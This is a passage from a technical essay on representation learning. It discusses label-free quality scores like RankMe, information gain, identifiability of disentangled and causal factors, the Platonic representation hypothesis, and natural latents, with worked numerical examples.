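The simple formulas also include impossible labellings. If each pair of images varies independently, G can put images 1 and 2 in the same class, and 2 and 3 in the same class, but 1 and 3 in different ones. With three images, 3 of the 8 possible patterns contain this contradiction. To produce consistent labels, Patel and Balestriero use an approximate method that labels the images one at a time and tends to give each the label of the earlier images it most resembles. They tested linear readouts for 33 models on tasks of this kind,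 again generated from EfficientNet's kernel. Models with higher average accuracy also tended to have accuracy that varied less from task to task.

### Scores that use no labels

Other researchers have looked for a number that we can calculate from the representation alone, without labels or an explicit prior. One of the best known is RankMe, which estimates how many directions the features really use. It starts with the singular values of the features, which are proportional to the standard deviation along each independent direction if the features are centred. After dividing them by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it calculates

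RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Variances of 1 and 1 give shares of 1/2 and 1/2 and a RankMe of 2. Variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give shares of 3/4 and 1/4 and a RankMe of 1.75. If an encoder's image representations vary almost entirely along one direction, RankMe is close to 1.

A high RankMe is appealing because classes are often easier to separate with a straight cut when the features vary in more directions. But noise can raise the score just as useful variation can. If we add a pure-noise feature with variance 1 to the pair with variances of 1 and 1, RankMe rises from 2 to 3.

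*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, August 2026) is the broadest test so far. It uses rank correlations to compare several such scores for 260 vision models with the accuracy of linear readouts on six datasets. A rank correlation is 1 if a score puts the models in the same order as their accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order.

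| Dataset | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| Foods | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Flowers | 0.09 | −0.76 |
| Places | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| Satellite images | 0.42 | −0.21 |

Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable score overall. It uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours to estimate how many numbers are needed to describe a point's position among nearby points. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. This is consistent with the positive correlations for RankMe, because a set of points can have few dimensions locally and many overall. For example, points along a winding wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the wire can bend through three dimensions.

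The result is in tension with LeJEPA's target, since an isotropic Gaussian has as many dimensions locally as it has overall. It doesn't refute LeJEPA, because the 260 models differ in many other ways and these are only correlations. Among the 32 self-supervised models, representations that pointed more evenly in all directions were also associated with higher accuracy on five of the six datasets, which is consistent with LeJEPA's target.

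RankMe looked much better within a single type of network. Arputharaj and colleagues grouped 234 of the models into four types, which gave 24 combinations of type and dataset, and RankMe had a significant positive correlation in 23 of them. But a wider network can have a higher RankMe simply because it has more features. When the researchers divided RankMe by the number of features, the correlation was significantly positive in only 1 of the 24 combinations and significantly negative in 8. The original score may still help a user choose between networks of one type, but it may mainly measure their size.

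The best score also depended on the readout. A measure of how tightly the representations cluster correlated at only −0.18 with the accuracy of linear readouts on CIFAR-100, but at −0.53 with the accuracy of a readout that copies the label of the nearest example. The study covers only image classification. It also applies RankMe to the features that public models provide, whereas the original RankMe paper applied it to the output of an extra network that researchers usually discard after training.

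Label-free scores rank encoders more accurately when the encoders have more in common. Balestriero and LeCun report a rank correlation of about 0.85 between LeJEPA's training loss and the accuracy of linear readouts on the dataset used for training. Adjusting the loss for the weight given to SIGReg raised the correlation to almost 0.99, although they chose the adjustment using the same correlations. All these encoders came from one training method, and ranking different settings of one method is much easier than ranking 260 models with different designs and training data.

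### A nearly perfect goal representation

RankMe uses no information about the task, so its failures may be unsurprising. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) examines a score that measures exactly the information a task requires. It studies simulated robots that learn from recorded journeys how to reach any given place in a maze. The robot receives a description of its current state and a representation of its goal. The goal can be represented by its distance from each of up to 256 landmarks. In theory, a complete list of distances is sufficient for choosing the best route.

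The system normally has to learn these distances from the recordings, but because the mazes were simulated, the researchers could calculate them exactly and see how much a perfect goal representation would help. In nine comparisons across five mazes and two learning algorithms, the exact distances were better twice and worse once. The other six differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

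The researchers then added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances and scored each representation by how well it preserved the true order of distances between places. Across the different kinds of noise, the correlation between this score and the robot's success was only 0.21 to 0.27, and none was distinguishable from zero. When noise affected only distant goals, the strongest level partly reversed their order, lowering the rank correlation with the true distances from 1.00 to −0.41, yet success fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points.

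One explanation is that the noise stayed fixed throughout training. A goal with the wrong distances still had the same recognisable description every time, so the learner could learn from the recordings how to reach it. Each experiment used at most eight training runs, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

The description of their own position limited the robots' performance. Sakib and colleagues added 256 wave-like functions of the coordinates already in that description. The new features contained no additional information, but they made nearby positions easier to tell apart. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, success rose from 32% to 84%.

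## Whether the structure of the world can fix which features are good

The best argument against defining good features relative to a task is that the tasks people face aren't a random sample of all possible tasks. There are 2⁵¹² yes–no questions about our 512 pictures, but most people would ask about shape, colour or position. Only about 66,000 questions depend on just one of those properties, and a linear readout can answer all of these from 28 features, one for each shape, colour and position.

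Real tasks may have a similar structure, because whatever produces the data often produces the answers too. An animal's species affects how it looks in a photograph, as well as what it eats and whether it bites. Baker and colleagues note that the usefulness of information depends on an agent's long-term tasks as well as its current one, and long-term tasks such as finding food change little. Features that follow the structure of the data might therefore serve nearly every task anyone will face, even if they aren't good for all 2⁵¹² questions. But we would need a way to find that structure without first deciding which tasks it should serve.

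### Information gain

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, argue that a task-specific definition of good features is too limited. A network trained only to predict labels can fit incorrect labels, and under neural collapse it can lose the details needed to outline, complete or generate an image.

Their alternative starts from the coding rate, the number of bits per input needed to store the features to within a chosen precision ε, if the features follow a bell-shaped distribution. For N inputs with d features each, arranged as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

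R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / Nε²) ZZᵀ)

The rate is high when the features spread over many directions. Now divide the inputs into groups, with N_k inputs in group k and features Z_k. The information gain is the number of bits we save by coding each group separately:

gain = R(Z) − Σ (N_k / N) R(Z_k)

To make the gain large, an encoder has to spread the whole dataset out while keeping each group compact. Buchanan and colleagues fix the scale of the features, since otherwise an encoder could raise the gain by multiplying every feature by 10. They report a theorem that, with enough dimensions and high enough precision, the best features put the groups in perpendicular subspaces. Each group also uses as many dimensions as it is allowed, with equal variation in all of them except possibly one.

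Take four equally common pictures: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Let the encoder have four features, give every representation a length of 1, and set ε² to 1/15. The gains in bits are:

| Encoder | Pictures grouped by shape | Pictures grouped by colour |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for each shape | 1.99 | 0 |
| One direction for each colour | 0 | 1.99 |
| One direction for each picture | 3.05 | 3.05 |

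The last row supports the book's argument. Keeping colour helps the encoder even if the groups are shapes, whereas it wouldn't help an encoder trained to predict shape labels. But an encoder with only two features can't give each picture its own direction, so whether shape or colour is the better choice depends on how we grouped the pictures.

People usually supply the groups. *ReduNet* (2021), an earlier paper on the same objective, describes grouping by given class labels as one typical setting. When there are no labels, Buchanan and colleagues treat the altered copies of each image as a group, so the choice of alterations again determines what the encoder may ignore.

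They also describe a way to find groups from the data alone, by merging points whenever doing so saves bits. On 358 noisy points from two lines and a plane, the method found the correct three groups when ε was close to the size of the noise. With a much smaller ε, every point became its own group, and with a much larger one, all the points merged. So the structure of the data did determine the groups here, given a sensible precision. But these points already lay on flat surfaces, and images don't. An encoder has to flatten images first, and if we also let it choose the groups for our four pictures, grouping by shape and grouping by colour tie.

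The objective works well for classification, the kind of task the groups were chosen for. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with it was 94.0% accurate, compared with 93.9% for the standard loss. When half the labels were randomly corrupted, it was 84.3% accurate, compared with 60.3% for the standard loss. SimDINO, a version that uses altered copies instead of labels, scored 77.3% on ImageNet with a linear readout, 1 point more than DINO, the method it simplifies.

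Compression alone does not determine what to keep, either. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026) compares codes that start from a feature with codes that start from the original data. The two can need the same number of bits for one task, but the code that starts from the feature can need more when a second task is added.

### Independent factors

The disentangled representations that Bengio and colleagues recommended also follow the structure of the data. They separate the underlying factors that produce the data, and if those factors are really in the data, nobody has to choose them.

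*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that unlabelled data can't identify the factors without further assumptions. Suppose that each image shows an object whose size a and brightness b are independent and follow standard bell curves, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other factors by rotating these by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

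Both u and v also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of a minus half the variance of b, which is zero, and for variables of this kind zero covariance implies independence. We can therefore describe the same images as generated by two independent factors, "large and bright" and "large and dim". Each image is as likely under one description as under the other, so no amount of unlabelled data can give us a reason to prefer one. But changing a single factor in one description changes both factors in the other. For example, increasing a by 1 while holding b fixed increases both u and v by 0.71.

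The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a probability density, and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist. If the factors don't follow bell curves, we can stretch each one until it does, rotate them together, and then reverse the stretching. The problem resembles Goodman's, where either "green" and "blue" or "grue" and "bleen" can serve as the basic vocabulary.

Assumptions about how factors become data can remove the ambiguity. Suppose each pixel is a weighted sum of the factors, and each factor is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The possible values of a and b then fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, so v must be 0 where u is largest. This means u and v are not independent, and a learner that looks for independent features can reject them. Independent component analysis, an established method in signal processing, relies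 on this difference. Independence alone is not enough to remove the ambiguity when the relationship between factors and pixels is curved.

The same paper tested the idea by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers couldn't pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. They also found no evidence that more disentangled models needed fewer labelled examples for later tasks, which was one of the main benefits disentangling was supposed to bring. Other methods and datasets might give a better result.

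Whether separate factors help also depends on the readout. Ng's results imply that a learner with an L2 penalty does equally well with (a, b) and (u, v). A learner with an L1 penalty does better with (a, b) if the answer depends only on size, and with (u, v) if it depends on size plus brightness. So even if we could identify the true factors, we would still need to know something about the tasks before calling them the best features.

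### What interventions add

Suppose we also have photographs taken after someone turned up the lights, which raised the average brightness b by 1 and did not change the size a. In the rotated description, the average of u rises by 0.71 and the average of v falls by 0.71. If we know that only one factor changed, we can reject u and v.

Causal representation learning builds on this idea. It uses data collected under several different conditions to look for variables that cause one another and that people can change by intervening. Causal features could be especially useful when inputs shift. In the training set where only triangles are red, for example, repainting the shapes at random would show that colour has no effect on the right name.

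The number of interventions needed depends on the assumptions. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that when the data are a linear mixture of the causal variables, the number of interventions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of variables. Each intervention may change several variables at once, and the learner doesn't have to know which. So few could be enough because ten interventions can give each of 1,024 variables its own pattern of "changed" and "unchanged". Lee and colleagues also give guarantees for finite samples, which earlier theory mostly lacked. More is required without assuming linear mixing. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) cites a proof that needs two interventions on every variable, each of which cuts that variable off from its usual causes. The paper describes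 interventional data as a weak form of supervision.

These methods have performed poorly even on a simple physical system. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested them on images from a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five causes were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five, so the images contained the necessary information.

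One causal method received 10,000 images from normal operation and 10,000 from an intervention on each cause. Its recovery score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.891 with images from a noiseless simulator but only 0.285 with real ones. Gamella and colleagues think it was too sensitive to noise in the light and the camera. Another method, which compares different sets of measurements of the same events, could not separate the two filter angles. None of the methods tested recovered the causes consistently, and most failed even on simulated data. The experiment shows that current methods often can't find causal features, not that those features would be bad.

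Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, raise the more basic objection that someone has to decide what counts as an intervention. In one of their examples, an agent can go to any of six positions. Positions 1 to 3 are on the left and 4 to 6 are on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even positions give −1. The question is whether "left or right" is a causal variable for the reward. A model that uses this variable predicts that going left gives +1 two thirds of the time.

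- If "go left" means choosing at random among positions 1, 2 and 3, the prediction is correct.
- If "go left" means taking the shortest walk to the left side, and position 2 is nearest, the agent always gets −1 and the prediction is wrong.

The positions and rewards are the same in both cases, and only the meaning of the action differs. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that there is no unique causal representation. By their definition, even a representation that gives every input the value 0 is causal, because it makes no false predictions about interventions. A useful representation must therefore meet further requirements.

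Even when a method succeeds, it typically recovers each variable only up to a reversible change of scale. For example, it might return either brightness or some curved function of brightness, and a linear readout may be able to use only one of them.

Using causal variables as features therefore means choosing a set of interventions instead of a task. This is often an improvement, because people usually know more about the actions they could take than about every question they might later ask. Causal features are well suited to later tasks that involve predicting the effects of those actions. For other tasks, such as identifying who took a photo, they may leave out the information needed.

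### Do different networks find the same features?

If the structure of the world determined which features are good, we might expect networks with different designs and training data to learn similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that this is happening, and suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

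Two networks may have different numbers of features, in different orders, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For each image, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network's representation and calculate the share that appears on both lists. If two lists of ten have three images in common, the score for that image is 0.3. The networks' alignment is the average score over all images. To compare an image model with a language model, they use captioned images and check whether images that are close in the image model have captions that are close in the language model.

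Among 78 image models, those that did well on more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of image models, even though the language models had learned from text alone. Huh and colleagues argue that this is partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

This explanation supports the idea of general-purpose features, but it derives them from tasks. When Huh and colleagues discuss why networks resemble brains, they likewise point out that we train networks on tasks that human vision evolved to perform. They also acknowledge that models that learn from different senses may not converge completely, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

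*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that the measures researchers use for alignment can make larger models look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what the models have learned.

The first is the number of features. A popular measure called CKA compares the complete tables of similarities between inputs. If two encoders each assign 1,000 independent random features to the same 1,000 images, their CKA is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they have nothing in common. With the nearest-neighbour measure, unrelated encoders score about 0.01 for 1,000 images and ten neighbours, however many features they have.

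The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers, and the best of 576 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of the 36 from two 6-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both. They shuffled which inputs went together, repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, and used the results as a baseline. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare all the similarities at once. Image and language models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same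 kind.

The agreement about neighbours appears to be real. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) found that more capable language models still align better with image models, including in recent generations, provided the captions are clean and informative. But alignment between image and language models remained far below alignment between two models of the same kind.

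Agreement between models doesn't show that their shared features are good. Two encoders trained on randomly repainted pictures could agree on every picture's neighbours and still be useless for naming colours. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, two different network designs both favoured colour over shape, which was no help on tasks that needed shape.

There is also direct evidence that training affects agreement between models. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns from images with captions, aligned unusually well with language models, but less well after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the training procedure and objective determine which tests of agreement independently trained models reliably pass.

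The agreement between image and language models is harder to attribute to similar training, since pixels and words have little in common on the surface. It is good evidence that both kinds of data reflect some of the same facts. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and caption writers mention what they think is worth mentioning. The models may therefore share only the part of the world's structure that people care about, and the need for informative captions fits this explanation. The shared features would then be useful for many human tasks but would still depend on human purposes.

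A better test would compare models with less similar data and objectives, and check whether the features they share are more useful on new tasks than the features they don't. We can't tell this from the correlation between alignment and performance, because better models may differ from worse ones in many other ways.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when models must agree, rather than measuring whether they do. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, which are variables they don't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's variable is.

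They assume that each observer's variable fully explains how the two parts are related. Alice then has her guarantee exactly when her variable Λ is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the two parts are independent, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and we toss it 100 times and then another 100 times. Each batch reveals the bias almost perfectly, because the chance that a batch has the wrong majority is below one in a billion. Once we know the bias, the first batch tells us nothing more about the second. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and the alternatives each fail one condition:

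| Variable | Makes the batches independent | Either batch determines it |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | yes | almost exactly |
| Number of heads in the first batch | yes | no |
| The bias and the day's weather | yes | no |
| A constant | no | yes |

The proof that the conditions are enough is short. Let M be any variable of Bob's that makes the two parts independent. Since Λ is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, it can't have more information in common with itself than the two parts have with each other:

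H(Λ|M) = I(Λ;Λ|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0

So M determines Λ. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use the whole first batch or the whole second batch as his variable, and Alice's variable has to be a function of each one alone.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one example, a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 is tossed in two batches of 1,000. Someone who has seen one batch is uncertain by only 0.058 bits on average about whether heads were in the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits on average. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair.

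Natural latents give a reason to expect representations to converge even without similar training. Any variable that fully explains how two parts of the world are related must contain their natural latent, so limited capacity favours storing it and little else. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example. Distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in another.

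But a natural latent still depends on a task. It keeps everything in X₁ that helps to predict X₂, and nothing else, so it is a minimal sufficient representation of X₁ for predicting X₂. The division into parts specifies that task. If the two parts are photographs of the same toy in different places, the natural latent is the toy's shape and colour, but if they are photographs of two toys of the same design in random colours and places, it is only the shape. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the observers have to agree on a division.

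Some divisions have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers are correlated, so conditioning on a constant doesn't make them independent, but neither height exactly determines anything informative about the other. The guaranteed precision also gets worse as the number of parts grows. Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a die into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500, instead of treating each roll as a part.

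The theorem also says nothing about format. Bob's variable determines Alice's, but a linear readout may be unable to extract it.

Even so, this may be the best proposal for finding features that serve many tasks, because much of what people want to know is about parts of the world they can't currently observe. We use what we see now to predict what will happen later, and what we learn in one place to act in another. Features that many distant parts of the world share should help with many of these tasks, though not with tasks that depend on a local detail, such as whether the seventh toss was heads.
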